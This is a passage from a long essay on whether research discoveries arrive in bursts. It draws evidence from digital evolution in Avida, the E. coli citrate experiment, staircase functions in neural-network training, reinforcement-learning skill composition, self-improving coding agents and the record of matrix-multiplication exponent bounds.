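For a burst to end, the supply of discoveries must also be limited. If each success kept making the next one easier, progress would keep speeding up instead of forming a cluster. The family of OR circuits ran out, and so would the four easy improvements in the opening example. A branching number below 1 also makes bursts end.

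Jumps are easier to get if the searcher also improves, but search effort can then no longer be assumed to be steady. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, niplav (2020) simulated an AI system on artificial mountain ranges, where height represented the system's ability to search. The higher it climbed, the larger the region it could examine for its next move. Nine of the 14 runs had at least one jump after the first step, and one jump made the system about 16 times more capable. The system's resources also grew by 0.1% per step, or nearly eightfold over a run. niplav ran each setting only once, thought the landscapes unrealistic, and called the conclusions "very haphazard". The simulation is useful mainly for showing how a better searcher can be a common cause of jumps in a landscape where no find is a component of any other.

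The dates of discoveries will seldom show which of these models is right, because a Klondike space, a reusable part and an improving searcher can all produce a gap followed by a cluster of discoveries. Removing a stepping stone, as Arthur and Polak did with the full adder, is a much better way to tell the models apart. Researchers can't remove a theorem from the history of computer science and rerun it, but they can do this kind of experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate.

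## Experiments on search in digital evolution and neural networks

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues removed the rewards for simpler functions, which could serve as stepping stones to complex ones, from the evolution of digital organisms. These organisms are programs that compete for processing time on a software platform called Avida. Each program is a loop of instructions from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Each population held 3,600 programs, and a run lasted nearly 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's generation time.

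A program that performed logic functions on 32-bit strings earned extra processing time, which let it copy itself sooner. In the standard setting, nine functions earned a reward. The simplest, such as NOT, doubled a program's processing time, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction available to programs was NAND, and EQU needs at least five NAND operations in the right arrangement. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

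They then changed which functions earned a reward and kept everything else the same:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried about 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million in the standard setting, so less searching can't explain why all 50 failed to evolve it. Fifty failures out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, but not with one close to 46%.

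The middle row covers all 36 ways of dropping one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in every case. The share of populations that evolved it fell from 46% to 34%, which could be chance (p = 0.08), though a modest real effect is also possible. So EQU needed some useful simpler functions in order to evolve, but no particular one. A historian with the record of a single population might have concluded, probably wrongly, that NAND or AND was the discovery that made EQU possible.

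This was because the programs reused parts. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced step by step, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler functions. In every successful population, one or two mutations completed EQU, but the rest of the code it needed was already there because programs had been rewarded for using it in other functions.

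Some of the steps were harmful when they happened. In the traced population, the mutation just before EQU broke the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared. EQU also depended on a harmful mutation in two other populations. A search that accepted only improvements would have missed these three routes, although it might have found others.

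The results call for some caution because the researchers chose a target that simpler rewarded functions could help build. They answered the objection that this favored their result by saying that evolutionary theory requires it. That is a fair reply for biology, but it doesn't tell us how often research problems have useful intermediate steps. Programs also tended to grow longer before EQU appeared, and populations rewarded only for EQU tended to have shorter programs, so part of the benefit of the simpler functions may have been extra room for new instructions. The experiment also measured only whether EQU evolved, not whether discoveries clustered in time.

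### Bacteria that evolved to use citrate

A long-running experiment provides a similar test in living bacteria. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor. They live on a small ration of glucose in a liquid that also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to use it after 15 years. After 30 years, it was still the only population that could (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

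In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) used the laboratory's frozen samples to restart evolution from ancestors of the population that had evolved to use citrate. The replays showed that earlier mutations had made this change more likely, even though the bacteria that carried them still couldn't use citrate.

It is less clear what the earlier mutations did. Leon and colleagues wrote that the genetic and ecological events that made the ability possible were not fully known, and argued that the lineage also had to keep its potential to evolve the ability until competition eased. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute how far the result depends on a rare sequence of historical accidents. After the long wait for a first, weak version of the ability, later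 mutations improved it, and its carriers took over the population and diversified. The new food supply would have encouraged this apparent burst of diversification even if the first mutation had made no later one easier to find.

### Staircases in neural network training

Training a neural network is also a search, though less blind than mutation. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. At each step, the training method (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD) takes some examples, calculates which small weight changes would reduce the error on them, and makes those changes. Researchers can add or remove stepping stones by changing what the network has to learn.

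Suppose each example has 1,000 inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀₀₀, each of them +1 or −1 at random, and the network must predict the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. The other 997 inputs are irrelevant, but the data doesn't label them as irrelevant. If *x*₁ is +1, the product is still as likely to be −1 as +1, so *x*₁ alone doesn't help predict it, and neither do any two of the three inputs together. There are about 166 million ways to choose three inputs from 1,000, and only one of them predicts the product.

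Now suppose the target is *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. It contains the same product plus two shorter terms, and this makes it much easier to learn:

1. The target averages +1 when *x*₁ is +1 and −1 when *x*₁ is −1, so *x*₁ stands out immediately.
2. Among examples where *x*₁ is +1, the target averages 2 if *x*₂ is +1 and 0 if *x*₂ is −1, so *x*₂ now stands out too.
3. Where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both +1, the target is 3 if *x*₃ is +1 and 1 if it is −1.

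Looking for one input at a time would take at most about 3,000 checks. A network's weights respond to the same clues in the same order, although the network doesn't check the inputs one by one.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied this difference through a measure called *leap complexity*. To find a function's leap, write it as a sum of products and put the products in some order. For each product, count the inputs that have not appeared in any earlier one, and note the largest count. The leap is the smallest value that this largest count can take under any ordering. In symbols, if *S*₁, …, *S*ₘ are the sets of inputs in the products, then

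Leap = min over orderings of max over *i* of |*S*ᵢ \ (*S*₁ ∪ … ∪ *S*ᵢ₋₁)|

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training time with *d* inputs grows as *d* to the power of the leap or 2, whichever is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Target | New inputs at each term | Leap | Conjectured growth in training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | *d*² |
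| *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 1, 2 | 2 | *d*² |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 3 | 3 | *d*³ |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅ | 3, 1, 1 | 3 | *d*³ |

At *d* = 1,000, *d*² is a million and *d*³ is a billion, so removing the two short terms from the full staircase should make training roughly a thousand times longer. Removing only the middle term should leave the exponent unchanged. This is a bit like the middle row of the Avida table, in that removing some steps does little harm to a search as long as the remaining gaps are small.

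The last target in the table should produce a burst, because most of the training time would go on finding the first three inputs, after which the network would need only one new input for each of the other two terms. Abbe and colleagues showed that, in the cases they analysed, the network picks up the relevant inputs in sequence, with training moving from one nearly flat region to the next. Steady training can therefore produce long pauses separated by quick drops in error.

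The general formula is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks learning a class of functions whose inputs follow a bell curve, under some extra assumptions about the training procedure. Real tasks aren't neat sums of products. Still, this is the clearest mathematical case of intermediate results changing how hard a search is while the final piece to be learned stays the same.

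### Whether language models learn to combine skills

Language models can be used to study stepping stones that are closer to what a researcher would call skills. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If every attempt scores zero, training has nothing to reinforce.

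Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform strings of text, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters until it had learned what each function did. In a second stage, they trained copies of this model in different ways. They then tested the copies on combinations of functions left out of the second stage, for example by having them apply one function to the output of another.

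RL on single functions brought the model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but its accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. RL on pairs raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, though the model had practised neither length. The training method also mattered. When the model was instead trained to imitate correct worked answers for the same pairs, it reached only 15% on new pairs and never passed 2.6% on chains of three.

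Yuan and colleagues also removed a stepping stone directly. They tested models on Countdown, a number puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. None of the models had been trained with RL on Countdown. A model that had practised combining string functions but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely. A model with only the basic skills solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers, and a model with both the basic skills and the string practice solved 35%. The ability to combine things carried over from one subject to another, which makes it an insight in the sense used here, but it helped only when the model had the basic Countdown skills. The transfer was also fairly weak, as accuracy fell to about 6% with four numbers.

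Other experiments also show that the parts matter. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that learned the basic skills before RL scored about 37% on the hardest generalisation test, compared with about 10% for one that only imitated answers to combined problems. The order of learning also depends on structure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models mastered Countdown solutions with evenly balanced parts before long, lopsided chains.

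Models that have learned skills separately often fail to combine them, however. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on the individual skills, but in almost all cases failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for tasks that mix insertions and deletions. Training on single steps gave little or no help with the mixed tasks, although training on the mixed tasks improved performance on both mixed tasks and single steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) added two-part problems to the training of a 4-billion-parameter model, and the model's accuracy on three-part problems rose from 40% to 69%.

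*Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees most directly with Yuan's result, and describes its own result as in tension with it. Its models solved chains of algebra problems. If the initial training included some two-part examples, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. If it included none, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately.

The most likely explanation is that the algebra model's first step was larger. Yuan's model began RL on pairs, some of which it could already solve, while the algebra model began on chains of three to five. If a model gets each link right one time in ten, it completes a chain of two once in 100 attempts and a chain of five once in 100,000, so a model that starts on long chains may never earn a reward.

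*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers trained a small network on one or two string operations and then gave it chains of five. With direct RL, the network never produced a correct answer, so it never received a reward. In another version, the researchers had the network answer one operation at a time, joined the answers together, and briefly trained it on the results. Only 77% of these joined answers were correct, but the network then improved steadily under RL, using half the generation budget of the failed attempt.

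The same warm-up mattered much less where the gap was smaller. On Python programs that combine three functions, direct RL reached 54.3%, while RL after the warm-up reached 55.6% on half the budget. An intermediate step can therefore halve the budget needed for one advance and determine whether another succeeds at all, depending on what the searcher could already do.

### Sudden learning after a long plateau

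RL can also produce the pattern that the original argument predicts, a long period of steady effort without visible success followed by a rapid rise. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, based their main test on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions in that form. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept any tape containing a given sequence of colours. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these, even with 128 attempts at each.

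RL with an all-or-nothing reward achieved nothing because the model never succeeded. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model improved for about 100 training steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. That was enough progress to make the all-or-nothing reward useful. After the researchers switched back to it, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

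Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, so the model made roughly 350,000 attempts during that plateau, at a constant rate. Computing power did not increase just before the jump. This is good evidence that steady effort can produce sudden progress, although the puzzles were variations of one type and a historian might count the jump as a single discovery.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (February 2026) offers a plausible theoretical mechanism. According to this theory, a model that trains on tasks of mixed length masters the short ones first, then spends a long time getting almost no reward on the next length. The few rewards it gets come mostly from lucky guesses, which teach it little. Once sound solutions are common enough to be rewarded regularly, the model can learn more from the same number of attempts. Training then makes sound solutions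 even more common, and accuracy climbs fast.

Sun and colleagues also compared two possible stepping stones of similar difficulty. After some basic puzzles, one copy of the model practised recognising patterns of colours, while another practised treating the colours as digits and comparing numbers. The first copy then almost completely mastered the target puzzles, which also involve finding patterns, but the second copy's success rate remained low. Because the copies had the same starting point and their intermediate tasks were similarly hard, the difference came from the content of those tasks.

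A plateau does not always end. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program. The early part of this run would have looked the same as that of the successful run if judged only by success rate.

The closest result to several advances at once came from another task in the same study, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model trained on six kinds of problem, such as rotating containers or added gravity. Its success rate on the mixture stayed near zero for a long period, then jumped to about 70% at around step 200. It could then solve 60–70% of some combinations it had never practised, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues attribute the jump to the model learning to write stable code for handling collisions, which every kind of problem needs. If so, the gains came from one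 widely useful insight rather than from each solution leading to the next. The model remained near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball's path repeat exactly.

### Programs that improve their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for better versions of itself. This is closer to automated research than the earlier examples, in which the searchers had their targets set for them. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. The newer system relies on tests instead of proofs.

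The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks an existing agent, and another model reads the record of that agent's failures and suggests an improvement. The agent edits its own code to make the change, and the system runs the new version on a programming test. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The underlying language models stay fixed, so all the gains come from better tools and working methods, such as more precise editing or trying several solutions and choosing the best.

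After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues compared this with three restricted versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system, which can return to any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
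| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but this result overstates the value of unpromising stepping stones. That version had to build on its latest agent even after a bad change, which no sensible research team would do. The version that always built on the best agent is a better comparison because it avoided that problem. It still finished about ten points behind the full system on SWE-bench.

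The full system's winning line of descent helps explain the gap. Its agents scored below their parents at rounds 4 and 56, and both times a later descendant did better than everything before it. As in Avida, a change that looked bad at the time was on the way to something good. (Zhang and colleagues didn't reverse those changes to see whether the later gains needed them, so the evidence on this point is weaker than in Avida.)

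These figures are noisy. The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks, so the eight-point lead over the version that always built on the best agent amounts to four tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its own result seems repeatable. The full system also cost more to run on SWE-bench, at about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without the archive or one in which the original agent made all the changes. Some of that difference probably comes from a rule that gave stronger agents longer tests, but the comparison does not hold spending constant.

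Zhang and colleagues say that certain agents in the archive led to an "explosion of innovations". That would be a cascade if those agents made later improvements easier to find, but the system also favors agents with high scores. Its selection formula makes an agent that scores 50% about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 20% and has the same number of offspring. A successful agent, like a famous result in human research, would therefore have more descendants even if improvements to it were no easier to find.

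The comparison with the original agent making all the changes tests whether a better agent is also a better searcher. The full system scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench, which suggests that it is, and that part of the progress came from agents getting better at search along the way. In the full system, 51% of new versions could still edit code, against 33% when the original agent did the editing.

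The later Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses which agents to build on by the performance of their whole line of descendants. This is meant to identify stepping stones, which are agents whose own scores are unimpressive but whose descendants do well. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people also wrote the fixed procedure that suggests improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system modify that procedure too.

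### Searchers that can plan

Human researchers can work towards a subgoal that earns no reward. A mathematician may spend months on a lemma that no journal would publish by itself, because she can see how it would help her prove a theorem. In Avida's terms, she gives herself credit for the simpler functions even when the environment gives none. People may therefore routinely cross gaps that stop a blind search, so the result of zero populations out of 50 is a poor guide to how often human research would fail.

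A planner can also change the method of search. The product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ is hard for gradient descent because knowing one or two of its inputs gives no clue to its value. But someone who suspects that the target is a single product can treat each example as an equation and solve them together by Gaussian elimination. With 1,000 inputs and no errors in the data, slightly more than 1,000 examples would normally be enough. The same method would work for a product of 50 inputs, which gradient descent would have practically no chance of learning.

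This has two opposite effects on the argument about bursts. Planning should make progress smoother by shortening many of the long plateaus. But when somebody finds a better method, many problems that had seemed hopeless can become easy at the same time. The remaining bursts would then come more from insights and better searchers than from small steps that happen to lie in a convenient order.

A planner still needs stepping stones and has to choose good ones. Judging by difficulty, number comparison seemed about as reasonable to practise as pattern recognition, but practising it didn't help. Shin and colleagues told their network how to divide each problem into parts, and they leave open how a system could discover such divisions for itself. In research, finding the right division is often most of the work, as when a mathematician has to work out which lemmas she needs.

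The Darwin Gödel Machine is somewhere between Avida and a human researcher. A language model analysed the agent's failures and proposed the next feature, so the changes were far from random, but the system still did better when it could return to agents that had looked mediocre. It used models from 2024, and an early-2025 model for some of the testing. Today's models are much stronger and may be better at identifying which unpromising ideas are worth pursuing. That could make a large archive less valuable, or more valuable if today's models can use old ideas that weaker models could not.

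Published papers already serve as an archive for scientists, but they leave out many failures and near misses of the kind that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept. An automated laboratory could store all of these cheaply. If the result with coding agents carries over, such a laboratory would have an advantage over human researchers even if it were no cleverer or faster.

The experiments don't show how common useful stepping stones are in real research. Lenski and colleagues picked a target that simpler functions could help build, and Yuan and colleagues wrote functions that fit together by design. Where researchers did less to arrange a path, as with the harder Manufactoria puzzles, the search sometimes failed. Algorithm designers work in a space that nobody arranged, and their only evidence about its stepping stones is what they have found so far.

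## The historical record of classical algorithms

Algorithm designers have left good records of what they found for problems that have exact answers and involve no learning from data, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. These properties let anyone check whether a new method takes fewer steps than the old one.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) is the broadest survey of such problems. Sherry and Thompson picked 11 common subjects from the courses taught at 20 leading universities and chose one textbook per subject for each decade since the 1960s. Some subjects had no early textbooks, so this gave 57 books. They collected algorithms from these books and more than 1,100 research papers, then grouped those that solve the same problem into 113 families of about eight algorithms each. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only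 if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem than that of any earlier method.

By that standard, the average family had only 1.44 improvements on its first algorithm. Just under half the families gained little or nothing, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because an algorithm that took far fewer steps replaced one that took exponentially many. A lack of progress does not show that improvements were hard to find, because some families may already have had the best possible algorithm and others may have attracted little attention.

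The annual rates don't show how unevenly the gains arrived. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth growth of chip performance with algorithms, which improve in large, infrequent steps. One example is the family of algorithms that find the best way to arrange a search tree, a structure for looking things up. In 1971 Donald Knuth cut the running time from exponential to the cube of the problem size. In the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to roughly the problem size times its logarithm, and no exact method has improved on that since.

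How large an improvement looks depends on the size of the problem. Going from *n*² steps to *n* log *n* reduces the number of steps by a factor of 100 when *n* is a thousand, but by a factor of more than 30 million when *n* is a billion.

| Problem size | Median yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
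| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

So the lumpiness of the record is partly a choice of yardstick. The choice doesn't affect when the improvements came.

The survey shows one busy period, the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known. The rate fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, that the easy improvements had already been found, or that researchers had moved to approximate methods. Because the improvements of the 1970s were spread across many unrelated problems, they look more like the result of a common cause than a cascade. A young field with many untouched problems would produce such a decade.

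Bursts within a single family are rarer. The clearest example is the search for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a method that took *n*³ steps. Within two years he had reduced this to *n*², and Michael Shamos had reduced it to *n* log *n*. Joseph Kadane reduced it to *n* in 1982, and progress ended there because any method has to read the whole list.

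Some runs like this would occur by luck. If all 113 families had been open to improvement for 50 years at the average rate, one or two would have had three improvements within some five-year period even if no discovery had helped another. This run also began when somebody posed the problem, so the easy improvements were probably there all along and nobody had been looking for them.

### Smooth averages

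*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), an earlier study, seems to point the other way. Grace examined logic solvers, game-playing programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She found that gains were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve from year to year, and that algorithms contributed from half to about as much as hardware did.

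The two findings are compatible, because averaging across many problems smooths out the jumps in each one. Suppose the best algorithm for each of 100 problems becomes ten times faster once, at a random time in a 20-year period. About five of the problems see a jump each year, and the geometric mean of all 100 speeds rises steadily, by about 12% a year.

Grace's data on logic solvers show uneven improvement across problems. She compared the best solving times for 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, two years apart. The ratio of new time to old was spread almost evenly between zero and one, so some problems took a tiny fraction of their earlier time while others hardly changed, and a few took longer. Solving times fell by 35% on average.

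A smooth record can also reflect growing computing power. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222. But the computing used for each record rose about ten-thousandfold after 1990, and Grace found it unclear how much of the progress came from better hardware. The steady growth is therefore weak evidence of how evenly the ideas arrived.

### Matrix multiplication

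Following a single problem for a long time helps show whether one discovery led to another. Matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third, has the longest well-known series of records. The school method for *n*-by-*n* grids takes about *n*³ multiplications, because the answer has *n*² entries and each needs *n* products. The *exponent*, written ω, is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach for large grids. Doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 2^ω for a method that reaches this exponent, compared with eight for the school method.

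In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying the method to larger matrices, by repeatedly dividing them into four blocks, saves an eighth of the multiplications at every level. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it cuts the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

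*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lists the main papers since then. The table adds the bounds, the methods and two later results from OpenAI.

| Year | Result | Upper bound on ω | What it built on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | Seven products for 2 × 2 matrices |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 | A new formula for much larger blocks |
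| 1979 | Bini and others | 2.780 | Formulas that are only approximately right |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | Approximate formulas for several products at once |
| 1981 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.496 | Schönhage's theorem |
| 1982 | Romani | 2.517 | Schönhage's theorem |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | Schönhage's theorem and a new "laser method" |
| 1987 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 | The laser method with a better starting formula |
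| 2010 | Stothers | 2.374 | The 1987 formula |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.373 | The 1987 formula |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.37286 | The 1987 formula |
| 2020 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.37286 (slightly lower) | A refined laser method |
| 2023 | Duan and others | 2.371866 | "Combination loss analysis", a further refinement |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and others | 2.371552 | Combination loss analysis |
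| 2025 | Alman and others | 2.371339 | Combination loss analysis |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | The same, with AI-assisted optimisation |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | Formulas for multiplying polynomials |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | Formulas for multiplying polynomials |

Progress has been very uneven. The bound has fallen from 3 to 2.25, and four of the 18 results account for almost nine-tenths of that drop: Strassen's first, Schönhage's, Coppersmith and Winograd's second, and OpenAI's first.

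The historical record is also clustered. Of the 17 results that followed Strassen's first, seven came between 1978 and 1987, and then there were none for 23 years. If results had arrived at a steady average rate of three a decade, the chance of a particular gap lasting that long would be about one in a thousand, and the chance of at least one of 17 gaps doing so would be under 2%.

Those dates could be off by a few years, which doesn't remove the long gap but could easily reverse the order of neighbouring results within the cluster. Coppersmith and Winograd announced their second result in 1987, but the journal version appeared in 1990. Using the later date raises the 2% to about 4%. Romani's paper is dated later than a better bound from Coppersmith and Winograd, so it was probably finished, or nearly finished, before theirs came out.

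### Whether the run of 1978–1987 was a cascade

The methods are better evidence of order than the dates. Pan's result came from a separate idea, but each step from 1979 onwards built on an earlier step. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) traces the same line from Bini through Schönhage and Strassen to Coppersmith and Winograd.

Bini and his co-workers allowed formulas with a small error that approaches zero as one parameter is adjusted. Such a formula can need fewer multiplications than an exact one, and for large matrices, removing the error adds little work. Schönhage then proved that a formula that computes several unrelated matrix products together with few multiplications also gives a bound on ω, so researchers had many more formulas to try. Strassen's laser method starts from a formula that does not look like a set of separate matrix products. It multiplies the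 formula by itself many times and extracts many separate products from the result, and Schönhage's theorem applies to these products. Coppersmith and Winograd used the same method with a better starting formula.

These steps probably could not have happened in the opposite order, since the laser method would have been of little use without Schönhage's theorem. This is one of the best examples of a cascade in the history of algorithms. Effort may also have risen because each new record attracted attention. But Strassen's surprising 1969 result must have attracted plenty of attention too, and nobody improved on it for nine years.

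In the later cluster, Andrew Stothers improved the bound in a 2010 thesis, and Virginia Vassilevska Williams announced a better one the following year. Aaronson, a computer scientist who blogged about her announcement, reported that she had worked independently and then used one of Stothers's ideas to simplify her proof. No one had improved the bound for 23 years, so two independent improvements at nearly the same time suggest that both researchers were responding to the same opportunity.

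Combination loss analysis, introduced in 2023, recovers savings that earlier versions of the laser method had thrown away. Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) describes it as a previously untapped source of improvements, from which a second paper benefited within months. One idea led to others in a cascade, but the gains kept shrinking. The first paper lowered the bound by about 0.0010, and the next three by 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.00016. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered it by another 0.00002 in October.

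Computing power helped with these last refinements. Dupont and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used parallel hardware to enlarge the calculation from about 25,000 adjustable numbers to 7 million. Ordinary optimisation gave about 60% of their improvement, and the rest came from AlphaEvolve, an AI system that rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best. Hanson had suggested in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* that perhaps good ideas are always plentiful, and researchers need better computers to explore them.

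AlphaEvolve had also set a record for small matrices in 2025. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that it multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method takes 49. Applying the new formula repeatedly to larger blocks gives an exponent of about 2.793, which would have been a record in 1978 but not in 1979. A record at one matrix size may not improve the best known exponent, which is what historians usually plot.

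### What the long pause was hiding

By the 2010s mathematicians knew that the laser method was nearing its limits. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved in 2015 that analysing powers of Coppersmith and Winograd's formula in the usual way could never bring the exponent below 2.3725, according to the problem page *Matrix Multiplication*, and that broad generalisations would stop at about 2.3078. Combination loss analysis got slightly below 2.3725. In Perkins's terms, researchers were in a canyon, a closed region that doesn't contain the solution, and they had proved where part of its boundary lay.

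The method that ended the stall turned out to be close to the work where the cascade had stopped. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) rewrote OpenAI's proof using a 1981 theorem of Schönhage's and a variant of a quantity that Coppersmith and Winograd had defined by 1990. The main addition is an inequality that shows how to add up what each product in a formula contributes to the bound when several products share one of their inputs.

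Doğan and colleagues first apply this to a formula that Strassen published in 1987. It combines two small products of size *n*, which share an input, at a long-run cost of *n* + 1 multiplications. The inequality then gives

*n* + 1 ≥ (2*n*)^(ω/3)

With *n* = 3, this means ω is at most 3 log 4 / log 6, or about 2.321. Applying one extra inequality to a formula from 1987 therefore gives a better bound than any the laser method produced in the following 39 years.

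The bound of 2.25 comes from a different formula, which multiplies two polynomials with *a* coefficients each using 2*a* − 1 multiplications. Doğan and colleagues measure how much matrix multiplication this task contains. The amount is at least *a*^(4/3) and at most (2*a* − 1)^(3/ω). For very large *a*, both bounds can hold only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4.

For more than three decades, a large improvement was a short step from published work, so a long quiet period does not show that nothing is within reach. But a step that looks short in hindsight may have been very hard to find. Nobody knew which inequality to try to prove, and steady, tiny gains after 2010 gave people a reason to keep working on the laser method.

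OpenAI's proof came from an internal model and was one of hundreds of results that the company released on 6 October 2026. Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI had asked the model to try about 4,000 problems, and that it used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. Although the proof relied heavily on the old tools, it wasn't the next step in the laser-method cascade. It came from a better searcher that had arrived from outside the field and was a common cause of advances in many fields at once.

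It did lead to a small cluster of follow-up work. By 9 November, Doğan and colleagues could list seven works by others that simplified or extended the proof, including two with explicit algorithms. None lowered the bound for square matrices, so none appear in the table. One of them, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), showed that the proof's ingredients could not give a bound below 9/4.

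On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Kasanmascheff reports that the company checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line, and that its model had been working on the lower bound since the October release. The earlier result probably helped by providing a target exponent.

The argument runs through a question about lists. A matrix method faster than 9/4 would make it possible to check a list for duplicates with a smaller circuit than is possible, and to show this the model first had to prove how large such a circuit must be. Computer scientists had been looking since the early 1970s for a proof that a problem of this kind needs a circuit that grows faster than the list. Outside researchers noticed it inside the matrix paper, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema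 de informática* (2026), which quotes one of them as saying that it may matter more than the matrix result. A historian who went by titles would have missed it. (The 2026 results on 3-SAT, 3SUM and shortest paths belong to a wider burst, which the next section covers.)

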